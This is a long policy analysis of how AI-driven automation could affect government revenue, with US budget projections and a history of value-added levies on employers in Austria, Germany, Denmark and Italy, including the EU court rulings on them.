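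Spending lags because Social Security pensions rise only in line with prices after retirement, so older pensioners miss out on the growth. Discretionary spending, which Congress sets each year and which includes defence, falls from 6.1 per cent of GDP to 4.5 per cent. Dynan and colleagues doubt that politicians would let this happen, since most of these categories have shown no trend relative to GDP for decades. They say the improvement may be "at least partly illusory". This should seriously worry anyone hoping that growth will fund the welfare state, because much of the projected saving comes from benefits and services falling behind incomes.

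Greater inequality improves the budget because the richest fifth of households pay an average of 25.9 per cent of their income in federal taxes, compared with 20.6 per cent for all households. Payroll contributions fall when more earnings are above the Social Security cap, but the increase in income tax revenue is larger.

The row with modest job losses gives little indication of what those losses would cost. In that scenario, 3 million people would be out of work because of AI at any given time, compared with the 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs lost to Chinese imports between 2000 and 2007. But Dynan and colleagues assume that the remaining workers make up for the missing labour, and they don't count the extra benefits that people without jobs would claim. They didn't estimate the result separately, so it matches the row above.

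The most informative row is the last one, where twice as much extra growth reduces the debt by no more than before. The reason is the tax rate on capital. Dynan and colleagues estimate it in stages:

1. New investments that earn only the normal return face a tax rate of about 10 per cent, a rough average of 6 per cent on equipment and 21 per cent on buildings.
2. Income from existing assets, and profits above the normal return, face 28 per cent. Companies pay 21 per cent, and shareholders then pay an effective 9 per cent on what is left, after allowing for delayed sales and for gains that escape tax when the owner dies.
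3. If half of AI's capital income is of each kind, the average is 19 per cent.
4. An allowance for tax evasion brings it down to 15 per cent.

If the richest fifth received the same gains as a mixture of pay and capital income, taxed at 25.9 per cent, debt would be lower by 94 percentage points of GDP instead of 49, ending at 81 per cent of GDP, well below today's level. Raising the rate on capital from 15 to 25.9 per cent is an increase of about 70 per cent, not far from the doubling of corporate rates that Price and Suresh say would match the rates on labour.

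For example, an economy without AI might have an income of 100 and pay 20.6 in tax. If AI adds 35 to income, all of it going to owners who pay 15 per cent tax on it, revenue rises by 5.25 to about 26. That is a quarter more revenue, but income has grown by 35 per cent, so the government would still run short if spending on pensions and health care grew as fast as the economy.

That calculation leaves out the wages of the 6 per cent of workers who lose their jobs. Dynan and colleagues also leave them out, because displaced workers may be low-paid and lightly taxed, but Price, Martineau and Wenger expect highly paid workers to be hit hardest. If the displaced workers had earned twice the average wage, and their pay became capital income taxed at 15 instead of 25.9 per cent, the government would lose about 0.8 of the 5.25 it had gained. This assumes that wages would otherwise have made up 60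 of the 100. The government would still keep most of the gain, as long as the extra growth arrives.

*How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (Iselin and Nunn, 2026) projects that rapid growth from AI could raise federal revenue by up to $216 billion by 2030. In its slow-growth scenario, revenue barely changes. The Congressional Budget Office expects a deficit of $2.2 trillion that year, about ten times the largest projected gain.

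### The shortfall that is already there

Gordon and Patel discuss that deficit in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, which Brookings published in August 2026. They argue that lawmakers are fixated on mass job losses, which may not happen, and neglect a debt that is already growing. Interest takes up more of the budget each year, which leaves less money to respond to the next recession or pandemic or to help workers displaced by AI. Even in the best of the four scenarios, debt reaches a record 126 per cent of GDP. Gordon and Patel doubt that any tax aimed only at AI could raise enough to change this. They would rather tax capital income in general more effectively, for instance through higher corporate and capital gains rates.

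A 10 per cent loss from ITIF's revenue figure of $4.7 trillion would be $470 billion a year, less than a quarter of the deficit the CBO already expects for 2030. But a deficit can come from high spending as much as from low tax revenue, so the debt alone doesn't show that revenue is under threat. Revenue is vulnerable because capital is taxed lightly, which would matter more as income moved towards owners of capital.

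Gordon and Patel also misread one of Dynan and colleagues' results when they write that debt falls most if AI costs workers their jobs and the gains go to the top. In the scenario where only owners gain, debt falls by the same amount as in the two scenarios before it, even though growth is twice as high. The much larger fall of 94 points requires labour to share in the gains, or capital to be taxed at the same rate as labour. The case for taxing capital is therefore stronger than Gordon and Patel's summary suggests.

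### Checking ITIF's threshold

*Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation*, a June 2026 column from the think tank ITIF, uses ITIF's revenue model to argue that the tax base is safe. The argument depends on the model's thresholds for labour's share, which are 52 per cent after one year and about 21 per cent after ten.

ITIF assumes growth of about 4.5 per cent a year, which includes inflation, and a tax rate on labour of only 17 per cent. Both assumptions make the tax base look safer than it is. The tax rate is so low because it is the average income tax rate for a single worker on the average wage, which leaves out payroll contributions. ITIF also treats every dollar no longer paid in wages as untaxed, which makes the base look less safe than it is, because much of that money would become taxable profit.

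The fall in labour's share that revenue can withstand after n years is

(R ÷ t) × (1 − 1 ÷ (1 + g)^n)

where R is revenue as a share of GDP (17 per cent here), t is the tax lost on each dollar that leaves wages, and g is the growth rate. Correcting the assumptions one after another gives these thresholds:

| Assumptions | Labour share at which revenue drops, year 1 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ITIF's own | 52.7%, reported as 52% | 21% |
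| Real growth of 2 per cent | 55.0% | 39% |
| Also, labour supplies three quarters of revenue | 55.5% | 43% |
| Also, the lost wages become profit taxed at 15 per cent | 52.5% | 16% |

The errors happen to almost cancel in the first year. Over ten years, the corrected threshold is lower than ITIF's, so ITIF's claim that revenue is unlikely to drop below today's level still holds, provided that the money no longer paid in wages goes to owners who pay tax on it. If it goes to replacing worn-out data centres, or to companies that book their profits abroad, the third row is more accurate.

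The 57 per cent that ITIF starts from is a 2023 figure, and it comes from a different data series from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 52.8 per cent for nonfarm businesses in 2026. The two are not comparable, so the lower figure does not mean that the country is about to cross ITIF's threshold.

The column adds that the fiscal impact on most economies would be "minimal" if domestic companies and consumers keep most of the productivity gains. The model can't support that claim because it leaves out spending. It also assumes the economy keeps growing in dollar terms, which rules out the falling prices that worry Price and Suresh.

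### How close the extreme case is

RAND measures losses against the revenue the government would have had without AI, while ITIF measures them against today's revenue, so both can be right. With real growth of 2 per cent a year and no AI, revenue would be about 35 per cent higher in 15 years. If AI takes over 15 per cent of working hours by then, and the government recovers nothing from new jobs or profits, revenue would still be 21 per cent higher than today if the lost jobs paid the average wage, or 8 per cent higher if they paid twice that. Falling short of the 35 per cent increase would be painful for a country with more pensioners to support, but the wage tax would still be a working source of revenue.

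In the 100-person economy, funding the welfare state from wages became impossible when labour's share of output fell to 30 per cent, because the welfare state needed that much. American employees now receive 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income. In Dynan and colleagues' projection, labour's share only falls from about 60 to about 44 per cent after three decades even when owners take all the gains, because the economy grows while wages mostly stay the same. On these estimates, the United States is far from the point where taxing wages becomes impossible. It is much closer to the case where a few highly paid people supply much of the revenue, and RAND expects AI to hit their jobs hardest.

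The weakest part of all these estimates is the assumed pace of displacement. RAND spreads it over 15 years, or at most 1 per cent of hours a year, and Dynan and colleagues phase in their largest job losses over 30 years. Both look slow for AI that already does a skilled programmer's day of work. If the same 15 per cent of hours disappeared within three years, ordinary growth would add only 6 per cent to revenue in that time. With no new jobs, no tax from AI profits and no extra growth, revenue would be 4 or 5 per cent below today's level if the lost jobs paid the average wage, and 15 per cent below it if they paid twice the average.

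## The Austrian and German plan to charge employers on value added

Since the late 1970s, Austrians and Germans have argued about a *Wertschöpfungsabgabe*, a value-added levy that would replace some or all of the contributions employers pay on wages. Critics call it a machine tax. Neither country has adopted it, but the debate has produced estimates of the required rate, the industries that would gain or lose, and the effects on jobs and pay.

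### Ehrenberg, Dallinger and Kern

Alfred Dallinger, a trade unionist who became Austria's social affairs minister, is the politician most closely associated with the levy, but *Die Wertschöpfungsabgabe als alternatives Instrument zur Finanzierung der sozialen Sicherung* (Schratzenstaller, Bach and colleagues, 2016) traces the debate to Herbert Ehrenberg, a Social Democratic labour minister in West Germany. German supporters feared that contributions on wages encouraged firms to replace workers with machines and so raised unemployment, according to Scherf's *Die beschäftigungspolitische und fiskalische Problematik der Arbeitgeberbeiträge zur Rentenversicherung*.

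Dallinger took up the idea in 1983 without a worked-out plan. He wanted more durable funding for the welfare state rather than extra revenue, according to the Austrian magazine Quart (2016), but opponents denounced him as a *Maschinenstürmer*, a machine-breaker. At its congress that autumn, Austria's trade union federation called for new ways to fund social insurance.

Schratzenstaller and colleagues say that a marked fall in labour's share of income set off the debate in both countries, though the fall was hard to see at the time. Schwarz, in *Lohnunabhängige Sozialabgaben*, written around 1985, notes that Austrian wages had risen from about 50 to over 60 per cent of national income in thirty years, then fallen by less than one percentage point between 1980 and 1983. Most observers thought the fall would be temporary. Schwarz was more concerned about how much wages already had to pay for.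 A typical worker cost an employer about 260,000 schillings a year and took home about 142,000.

Even so, Schwarz advised against moving all pension contributions to a new base. Employers paid more than 60 billion schillings a year into the pension system, so a small forecasting error could leave a gap of billions. He preferred to start with family benefits, which don't depend on what a worker has paid in. The government ruled out a levy for that parliamentary term and set up a working group.

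Christian Kern, Austria's Social Democratic chancellor, reopened the debate in 2016, according to Kontrast, a news site close to his party. This time, supporters suggested a pilot that would change only employers' contributions to the family benefits fund.

Germany's labour ministry commissioned a study of the levy, published in 2017, as part of a public consultation on the future of work. In September 2025, the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages) reviewed later research on the levy. According to its report, *Wertschöpfungsabgabe im Kontext der Sozialversicherungssysteme* (2025), the ministry said there had been no significant new findings since the 2017 study. Most of the evidence on the levy is therefore older than the current generation of AI.

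### How the switch works

Austrian employers pay most of their contributions on wages up to an earnings ceiling. Under the levy, they would pay a lower rate on a broader base with no ceiling. The net version covers wages, profits, interest and rent, and the gross version adds depreciation. Employees would keep paying their own contributions on wages, which preserves some of the link between their contributions and benefits.

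Schratzenstaller and colleagues collected estimates of the rate on gross value added that would raise the same revenue as the existing contributions:

| What the levy would replace in Austria | Current rate on wages | Rate on gross value added |
|---|---|---|
| Employers' pension contributions (1976) | 8.75% | 4.75% |
| Employers' family contributions (1997 study) | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| Employers' health contributions (2003) | 3.65% | 1.8–2.6% |
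| All employers' contributions and payroll taxes (2005) | 29.3% | 11.6% |

The last row comes from *Analyse alternativer Finanzierungsformen der sozialen Sicherungssysteme* (Guger, Knittler and colleagues, 2008), a study for the Austrian social affairs ministry.

Value added can be calculated by subtracting purchases from sales or by adding up wages, profits and its other components. The two methods should give the same result, but EU law forbids a second VAT. Breuss, Schebeck and Walterskirchen (1997) conclude in *Wertschöpfungsabgabe als Alternative zu lohnbezogenen Dienstgeberbeiträgen zum Familienlastenausgleichsfonds* that a levy based on subtraction would be too similar to VAT, so they favour adding up the components.

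### Two firms with the same value added

Suppose the furniture maker from the first section competes with a rival that has the same value added but more machines and fewer staff. Neither firm pays interest or rent. Employers' contributions are 25 per cent of all wages, and the government sets each levy so that the two firms together still pay $120,000.

| | Furniture maker | Automated rival | Both firms |
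|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 360 | 120 | 480 |
| Depreciation | 60 | 180 | 240 |
| Profit before contributions | 180 | 300 | 480 |
| **Gross value added** | **600** | **600** | **1,200** |
| Payroll contribution, 25% of wages | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Gross levy, 10% | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Net levy, 12.5% | 67.5 | 52.5 | 120 |

Under the gross levy, the furniture maker pays 30 less and the rival pays twice as much as before. The net levy shifts only 22.5 of the charge from the furniture maker to the rival, because the rival can deduct depreciation on its machines.

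A firm gains from the gross levy if wages make up a larger share of its value added than average, which is 40 per cent in this example. The Austrian rates for 2005 imply nearly the same threshold, since 11.6 is about 40 per cent of 29.3. For the family contribution alone, Breuss and colleagues put the threshold at 50 per cent.

Suppose the furniture maker automates too, and its accounts now resemble its rival's. Total wages fall to 240, and the payroll contribution raises 60 instead of 120. The gross levy still raises 120. The net levy raises 105, because some of what used to be wages is now depreciation, which it doesn't tax. The gross levy does tax depreciation, so it protects revenue better but is harder on investment.

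In *Auswirkungen des Ersatzes der lohnbezogenen Arbeitgeberbeiträge zur Sozialversicherung* (2018), the German economist Bert Rürup lists property and housing companies, energy suppliers and farmers among those that would pay more, and machinery makers, builders, electrical equipment firms and chemical companies among those that would pay less. The industries that would pay more are not the ones the phrase "machine tax" suggests. Guger and colleagues estimate that a full switch in Austria would have raised the energy industry's payments from 6.8 to 11.6 per cent of its value added in 2005 and cut its operating surplus by about a third. As with a tax on output per worker, energy companies would pay more whether or not they had replaced any workers.

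Self-employed people would also lose, because their profit is partly pay for their own work. Breuss and colleagues point out that the self-employed receive about a sixth of Austria's family benefits but contribute very little, so some of them may be paying too little now. But a tax on automation is not aimed at shopkeepers who earn a modest living. Schratzenstaller and colleagues suggest an allowance for small firms, which would require a higher rate for everyone else.

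### Yield, fairness and paperwork

Schratzenstaller works at WIFO, the Austrian Institute of Economic Research, which has studied the levy since the 1980s. She and three German co-authors assessed the levy's long-run yield, efficiency, effects on jobs and incomes, and administrative cost. The four wrote in a personal capacity, drawing on their study for the German labour ministry. They reached no final verdict because they found too little empirical research.

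Between 2000 and 2005, value added in Austria's private sector grew by 23 per cent and wages by 16 per cent. A levy on value added that matched the existing contributions in 2000 would have raised €900 million more than they did by 2005. Firms or their workers would have paid the difference, so a switch is revenue-neutral only at the start. Schwarz intended this, because he saw little point in the upheaval unless the new base eventually raised more than the old one.

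Schratzenstaller and colleagues warn that past growth is a poor guide to the future, and they saw no sign in 2016 that Austria's contribution base was collapsing. Companies can also disguise or move profits more easily than wages, particularly if they operate in several countries.

Whether the switch is efficient depends on how people see employers' contributions. If people see them as part of a worker's pay, set aside for a pension, a charge on capital would be a worse way to raise the money. If people see them simply as a tax, the contributions already favour machines over workers, and the levy would be more neutral between the two.

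That makes the levy easiest to defend for family benefits and hardest for pensions. But in 1985 family benefits accounted for only 4.5 percentage points of employers' charges, which totalled about 30 per cent of wages.

The levy would affect hiring most for people on low and middle pay, because it has no earnings ceiling. Suppose employers pay contributions of 25 per cent on earnings up to 70. They pay 10 for a clerk who earns 40 and 17.5 for an engineer who earns 200. With a levy of 10 per cent, they would instead pay 4 for the clerk and 20 for the engineer. This would partly solve the problem that capped contributions miss most of the income of a few very productive workers. The pilot that supporters proposed in 2016 would not have helped with this, because it would have replaced the family contribution, which has no ceiling.

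Firms that compete with imports would struggle to pass the levy on to customers, because foreign producers don't pay it. Owners would probably bear part of it at first. But firms can invest abroad more easily than most workers can move there, so Schratzenstaller and colleagues expect employers' contributions to fall on workers in the long run. If so, a levy aimed at capital could redistribute much less than its supporters hope. If firms did raise prices, poorer households would lose the most relative to their income. The levy could then be harsher on them than VAT, which has lower rates for some essentials.

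Collecting the levy would take more work than collecting contributions. Employers know their wage bill every month but their profit only at the end of the year, so they would pay in advance and settle up later. Tax officials would have to decide how much of a lease payment or licence fee is a return on capital and how much is an ordinary purchase. They would also need special rules for banks, whose interest income makes their value added negative under the usual calculation. Schratzenstaller and colleagues think firms' existing accounts make this manageable.

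### What the models predict for jobs and pay

The most favourable Austrian estimate comes from Breuss and colleagues, who used WIFO's model of the national economy to simulate switching the family contribution to value added. They estimated 21,000 more jobs after seven years, or 13,000 if firms moved capital abroad in response. In the long run, real wages would be almost 1 per cent lower and output about the same, because slightly more people would be working with less equipment.

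The Federal Chamber of Labour, which represents employees, commissioned that study. Austria had about 3 million employees at the time, so employment would have been 0.4 to 0.7 per cent higher. With wages almost 1 per cent lower, workers as a group would have earned slightly less than without the reform.

Berger, Strohner and Thomas (2017), in *Die Wertschöpfungsabgabe bremst Investitionen und Wohlstand*, found even smaller gains in jobs. They work at EcoAustria, a research institute in Vienna, and name no client in the paper. They used the institute's PuMA model, which simulates how firms, workers and households respond to one another, to estimate the effects of cutting employers' contributions by €1 billion and charging the same amount on profits and interest. The table shows the differences from an Austria without the reform.

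| | Year 2 | Year 10 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | −1.02% | −0.76% | −0.74% |
| GDP | +0.05% | −0.12% | −0.24% |
| Net hourly pay | +0.29% | +0.03% | −0.09% |
| Employment | +0.10% | +0.03% | −0.01% |
| Employment of low-skilled workers | +0.17% | +0.13% | +0.15% |
| Employment of highly skilled workers | +0.04% | −0.10% | −0.32% |

Labour becomes cheaper straight away, so firms hire a few more people. They also buy less equipment, but this takes years to show in the total stock of machines and buildings. As the stock falls below what it would have been, workers produce less and the demand for them falls back. Low-skilled workers keep their gains, while highly skilled workers lose jobs.

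The percentages are small because the reform is small. Austrian GDP was about €360 billion at the time, so a long-run loss of 0.24 per cent is nearly €900 million a year, almost as much as the amount of tax the reform shifts. Household consumption, a better guide to living standards, falls by only 0.1 per cent. Berger and colleagues also report a long-run fall in productivity of 0.57 per cent, which looks odd because their results for GDP and employment imply that output per worker falls by only 0.23 per cent.

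With a full switch at 11.6 per cent, about 60 per cent of the levy would fall on income other than wages. That part would equal 7 per cent of the value added the levy covers, more than ten times the shift Berger and colleagues simulated. The effects of a change that large might not grow in proportion to their results.

German simulations also differ in their results. Schratzenstaller and colleagues report that a 1985 University of Bonn model predicted long-run harm, while a 2000 study by the consultancy Prognos tended to find more jobs. The Hans Böckler Foundation, which is close to the German unions, commissioned the Prognos study.

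Rürup's 2018 study for the Deutsches Institut für Altersvorsorge, a pensions institute, found positive effects on employment and no lasting harm to investment. One of its scenarios assumes that the government spends more. The public sector would save money under the levy because it has a large wage bill and little profit, and Rürup says a switch makes sense if the government spends much of the savings on growth and jobs. Any jobs created this way would be partly due to that spending, which another tax could also fund.

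### The dispute over investment

Supporters say the levy would end a penalty on hiring. Kontrast puts contributions at about 41 per cent of wages, compared with a 25 per cent tax on company profits. The penalty is real, but the comparison exaggerates the gap, because shareholders also pay tax on dividends and workers get pensions and health care for their contributions.

Suppose a firm can pay a person 40 a year to do a job, or use a machine that costs 45 a year, of which 30 is depreciation and 15 is the return its owner needs. The table shows the value added each must produce to cover its cost, at the same tax rates as for the two firms.

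| | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| No charge | 40 | 45 |
| Payroll contribution, 25% of wages | 50 | 45 |
| Gross levy, 10% | 44.4 | 50 |
| Net levy, 12.5% | 45.7 | 47.1 |

Without any charge, the person costs the firm less than the machine. The payroll contribution makes the machine less expensive, so the firm chooses it. Under either levy, the firm chooses the person again.

Opponents worry more about the right-hand column. Suppose another machine costs the same, does something no person can do, and produces 46 a year. It is worth buying today, but under either levy the firm would neither buy it nor hire anyone in its place.

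Köppl-Turyna (2016) argues against the levy in *The value-added levy*, written for Agenda Austria, a free-market think tank in Vienna. She calculates that it would reduce investment and eventually harm the labour market, and that it would mainly hit the smallest businesses and the liberal professions, such as law and medicine. She also rejects the phrase "machine tax", arguing that a levy on wages and operating profit amounts to a higher corporate income tax that also covers borrowed money. This fairly describes how the levy treats capital, but the revenue also funds a cut in labour costs.

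Supporters who expect the plan to create many jobs have to make three assumptions. The first is that employers would use the savings to hire. If past contributions came out of workers' pay, a cut would eventually raise pay instead. The second is that relative costs would change enough to affect hiring. The economist Bruno Rossmann doubted this in 1986, when one version of the plan would have replaced a contribution of 11.35 per cent of wages with a levy of 7.4 per cent of value added. The third is that capital would stay in the country. In Breuss and colleagues' model, the number of new jobs falls from 21,000 to 13,000 if capital can leave.

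Opponents have to assume that the levy would cut investment sharply and that less investment means lower wages. Investment would fall less if much of the profit were rent. The link to wages is plausible while people need machines to do their jobs well, and both Austrian simulations support it. It is less clear when machines do the whole job, since fewer machines could then mean more demand for workers.

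The opponents have the better case for Austria as it was in 1997 or 2017. Even the study commissioned by the employees' chamber found that the levy would lower real wages. Under rapid automation, however, revenue from contributions would fall quickly, and protecting investment would do less for wages. The Austrian simulations don't cover rapid automation, and Rürup's baseline has output per hour growing by an ordinary 1.3 per cent a year. He recommends considering the levy if technology starts to cause large and lasting job losses.

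### Why neither country has adopted it

The levy's opponents had more to lose than its supporters had to gain. A full switch could have taken a third of the energy industry's surplus, while many firms with an average mix of labour and capital would have been little affected. Austria's Economic Chamber, WKÖ (2015), welcomed the government's decision to leave a levy out of its 2015–16 tax reform. When Kern raised the idea again the following year, his conservative coalition partner refused, and he lost office in 2017.

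Business groups also want cheaper hiring, but they don't want a charge on profits to fund it. The same chamber, WKO, has called for a cut in employers' charges to 24 per cent of gross pay, funded by efficiency savings or the general budget. It cites an EcoAustria estimate that a cut of €7.5 billion would create 40,000 jobs and recover over half its cost. Taxpayers could still have to cover more than €3 billion a year.

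The need for such a charge has also never looked urgent enough. Schratzenstaller and her co-authors concluded in their German study that governments should probably use indirect taxes, such as VAT, if they want capital to contribute more. The Swiss government saw no need to act when it examined the effect of robots on social insurance. If money ran short, it would rather adjust existing taxes on consumption, labour and capital than introduce a new one that might hold back productivity.

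Germany would also face legal questions. The parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, examined them in *Einführung einer Wertschöpfungsabgabe zur Finanzierung der Sozialversicherung* (December 2025). Some legal scholars used to argue that the constitution gave parliament no power to create such a levy. The research service thinks a 1987 Constitutional Court ruling has probably settled that point. The case concerned social insurance for artists, which is partly funded by the companies that sell their work, and the court took a broad view of who can be made to contribute. It is less certain that the ruling would justify charging firms in every industry, including firms without employees.

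A harder problem is that replacing the employer's share of contributions with a levy on value added would probably weaken the legal protection of German pensions. The German constitution can protect a pension claim as property if the claim rests substantially on the worker's own contributions, and the constitutional court counts the employer's share as the worker's own. A levy on value added is not tied to an individual worker in this way. In Germany, contributions on wages therefore give pensions legal protection as well as the political protection Roosevelt wanted.

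## Denmark and Italy: two levies on value added that became law

Austria and Germany only studied a value-added levy, but Denmark and Italy each passed one. Denmark's applied from 1988 to the end of 1991, and Italy's has applied since 1998. Both replaced employer contributions. The European Court of Justice found the Danish tax unlawful and upheld the Italian one, but Italy has since chosen to remove most private-sector pay from the tax base.

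### Denmark's labour-market contribution

By late 1987 rising wage costs had made Danish firms less competitive, and the government did not want to devalue the krone. Tax minister Anders Fogh Rasmussen proposed making labour cheaper instead, in a speech printed in the Danish parliamentary record, Folketingstidende's *Forslag til lov om ændring af forskellige skattelove* (1987). Employers would stop contributing to five schemes, including unemployment insurance and a training fund. In 1988 those contributions would have cost them 5,837.60 kroner for every full-time employee after the first. The charge was the same for a cleaner as for an engineer, so it was highest relative to wages in firms with many low-paid staff.

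The government kept the five schemes and covered the lost revenue with a new levy, the *arbejdsmarkedsbidrag* (labour-market contribution, or AMBI). Firms paid 2.5 per cent of the base they already calculated for VAT. The government also compensated them for two other charges and cut the time employers had to fund sick pay from five weeks to one. Altogether the reform relieved firms of about 10,300 kroner per full-time employee, according to the European Court of Justice's *Lady & Kid A/S and Others v Skatteministeriet* (2011).

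AMBI, like VAT, left out exports and investment, although Fogh Rasmussen called the levy neutral between labour and capital (Folketingstidende, 1987). At 2.5 per cent, the furniture maker from the first section would have paid 7.5 on its VAT base of 300, half of the 15 it would have paid on its full value added of 600.

Imports, however, were taxed. A shop that bought a loudspeaker abroad for 100 and sold it for 150 could not deduct the 100, so it paid AMBI on the full 150. VAT also taxes the full 150, but it taxes 100 at the border and 50 in the shop. AMBI was therefore a tax on what Danes consumed, whether it was made in Denmark or abroad.

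The plan had wide support, partly because it gave firms more than it took. In the first parliamentary debate, reported in Folketingstidende (1987), the Conservative Kent Kirk said the relief was worth about 12.5 billion kroner a year and the levy would raise about 9.5 billion. The government expected this reform and a package of tax cuts for exporters to create 50,000 to 70,000 extra jobs within three or four years. Aage Frandsen of the left-wing Socialist People's Party thought 30,000 to 35,000 more realistic. His party had wanted to tax value added since the early 1970s, but he called this version a gift to employers, who might spend it on bigger company cars. Because the reform also gave firms a net tax cut of about 3 billion kroner a year, nobody could have used later job figures to isolate the effect of changing the tax base.

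Firms with a base of up to 200,000 kroner were exempt, but firms above that limit paid the levy on their whole base, so a firm with a base of 201,000 owed about 5,000. The Social Democrat Mogens Lykketoft warned that owners would split their firms to stay under the limit. Exempting the first 200,000 kroner for every firm would have removed this incentive but cost another billion kroner.

### A VAT under another name

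The government had considered raising VAT instead, but chose AMBI because of when prices would change, according to Folketingstidende's *Forslag til lov om ophævelse af lov om arbejdsmarkedsbidrag* (1991), the bill that repealed the levy. Shops pass on a VAT increase at once, whereas lower labour costs take time to reach prices, so a switch to VAT would have made prices jump before the savings could lower them. AMBI did not appear on invoices, and officials expected firms to pass it on about as slowly as they passed on the savings in labour costs.

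By 1991 firms had learned that AMBI worked like VAT, and the government replaced it with three more points of VAT, taking the rate from 22 to 25 per cent on 1 January 1992. The bill shows how closely the two matched:

1. Goods priced at 100 kroner before VAT cost the customer 122 at the old rate.
2. The 100 included 2.5 of AMBI. Firms had on average 155 days to pay it, and with interest at 10 per cent the delay reduced its real cost to 2.39.
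3. Without AMBI the price before VAT would fall to 97.61.
4. Adding VAT at 25 per cent gives 122.01, so the customer pays the same as before.

AMBI was due to raise about 9.8 billion kroner in 1992, roughly 1 per cent of GDP, and by that measure it was a successful tax. The calculation that made the switch painless also helps to explain why it was illegal.

### Why the Court ruled against Denmark

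The EU's ban on a second VAT was in Article 33 of the Sixth VAT Directive of 1977 and is now in Article 401 of the 2006 directive. Two importers, one of animal feed and one of loudspeakers, sued to recover the AMBI they had paid in 1988 and 1989.

In *Dansk Denkavit ApS and P. Poulsen Trading ApS v Skatteministeriet* (31 March 1992), the European Court of Justice compared AMBI with the essential features of VAT. VAT applies generally to goods and services in proportion to their price, and firms pay it at each stage of production and distribution on the value they add there.

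Denmark pointed out that AMBI did not appear on invoices and that importers paid it at the first sale instead of at the border. AMBI also covered firms outside the VAT system. Those that could not calculate their value added in the usual way paid on an estimate, set at their wage bill plus 90 per cent. The Court held that a tax can be unlawful without resembling VAT in every respect, and that these differences did not change the nature of AMBI.

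Denmark then asked the Court not to apply the ruling to past years. It argued that AMBI had supplied 4 per cent of government revenue and that claims from even some of the 150,000 to 200,000 taxpayers would overwhelm the courts. The Court refused because the rule had been clear in 1987 and the European Commission had raised the problem within weeks of the levy's introduction.

The ruling came three weeks before the last instalment was due. According to Folketingstidende, the state could no longer collect the 4.2 billion kroner, a net loss of about 2.8 billion after the resulting rise in other taxes. The government proposed to make up the loss by giving firms less time to pay their VAT.

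Refunds were a larger worry. European Voice (1996) reported that Denmark might have to repay up to 7.5 billion ecu, the unit that preceded the euro. The tax ministry argued that some firms deserved no refund because they had saved as much in abolished contributions as they had paid in AMBI. In Lady & Kid, the Court rejected this argument too. A state can refuse a refund only if the firm passed the unlawful tax on directly to its customers. A government that replaces contributions with a levy may therefore have to repay the levy if it turns out to be unlawful, and it cannot deduct the abolished contributions from the refund.

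Since 1994, Denmark has used the abolished AMBI's name, *arbejdsmarkedsbidrag*, for a charge on workers' own earnings. The rate started at 5 per cent and has been 8 per cent since 2008, according to Folketinget, the Danish parliament. In its first year the new charge raised 2.6 per cent of GDP, well over twice as much as AMBI, which had replaced employers' payroll charges.

### Italy's regional tax on productive activities

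Italy's version is much closer to a tax on output. Romano Prodi's centre-left government introduced the *imposta regionale sulle attività produttive* (IRAP) by decree in December 1997. From 1998 it replaced several levies, including health contributions, a local tax on profits and a tax on companies' net worth. *Fiscal devaluation in hard times* (Bordignon, Schmitz and Turati, 2017) describes two aims. The first was to correct the effects of high taxes on profits, which encouraged evasion, discouraged investment and, because firms could deduct interest, encouraged borrowing. The second was to make the regions accountable for their spending by giving them a tax of their own, because they kept overspending on health care and relying on the national government to bail them out.

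For an ordinary firm, the base is the value of its production minus purchases and depreciation, as in the net version of the Austrian plan. The rate was 4.25 per cent at first and 3.9 per cent from 2008. The Court's judgment gives 4.5 per cent, which looks like a mistake. Public bodies pay 8.5 per cent, and farmers used to pay 1.9 per cent. In its first decade IRAP raised a little over 2 per cent of GDP a year, about twice what AMBI had raised in Denmark.

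The tax is linked to health spending partly through its rate. The original law let regions change the rate by up to one percentage point from 2000, although later governments suspended and restored this power several times. In 2006 an increase became compulsory for regions with health-system deficits. Abruzzo, Campania, Lazio, Molise and Sicily have had higher rates since then. This makes a region's overspending visible to local firms, but it also leaves several of the poorer regions with the highest rates.

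| | AMBI | IRAP as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1988–1991 | From 1998 |
| Main rate | 2.5% | 4.25% |
| Figures used | VAT returns | Profit and loss account |
| Exports | Exempt | Taxed |
| Imports | Taxed in full at first sale | Deducted like other purchases |
| New equipment | Deducted at once | Deducted as it wears out |
| Furniture maker's base | 300 | 540 |

IRAP therefore follows the origin basis, whereas AMBI followed the destination basis.

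### Why IRAP survived in court

A cooperative bank in Cremona sought a refund of its IRAP payments for 1998 and 1999, arguing that IRAP was also a second VAT. Advocate General Christine Stix-Hackl, whose job was to advise the judges, concluded that EU law prohibited the tax, according to the European Court of Justice's *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-475/03* (2006). Fourteen governments besides Italy's, including Denmark's, submitted their views. On 3 October 2006 the judges upheld the tax against the Advocate General's advice, which Taxation's *Against the odds* (2006) called most unusual.

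The European Court of Justice's judgment in *Banca popolare di Cremona Soc. coop. arl v Agenzia Entrate Ufficio Cremona* (2006) rests on two differences between IRAP and VAT. The first is that firms charge VAT on each sale in proportion to the price, but calculate IRAP once a year from their accounts. That calculation includes items such as depreciation and changes in stocks, which have no direct connection with any sale.

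The second difference is who is meant to pay. VAT is designed to fall on the final consumer, because every firm in the supply chain can deduct the VAT it has been charged. A firm cannot tell how much IRAP is included in the price of its supplies, and not every firm can raise its own prices enough to recover the tax. The Danish government, by contrast, planned from the start for consumers to bear AMBI. It used the VAT base for the levy and collected it in parallel with VAT.

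The second point is economically weaker than the first. Competition can also stop a shop from passing on a VAT increase, and the Italian court that referred the case had argued that IRAP collected along the whole chain equals the rate times the final price. But under the judgment, other governments can tax firms on value added if they calculate it from company accounts and do not design the tax to be passed on to consumers.

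Italian firms calculate value added by subtracting costs from the value of production, and the Court did not object. This suggests that Breuss and colleagues were too cautious when they advised Austria against the subtraction method.

Firms cannot easily avoid a levy on domestic consumption by moving production, but under the EU rule such a levy has to be part of VAT. A separate levy is legally safer if it falls on production, which firms can move.

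### How the base came apart

Firms objected most to paying IRAP in years when they made a loss. If the furniture maker's sales fall and its profit of 180 turns into a loss of 60, while its wage bill stays at 360, its IRAP base is 360 minus 60, or 300. At 3.9 per cent it still owes 11.7, which increases its loss to 71.7.

The same feature made IRAP a steady source of money for hospitals, whose costs don't fall in a recession. The furniture maker's IRAP payment has dropped by only 44 per cent, even though its profit has disappeared.

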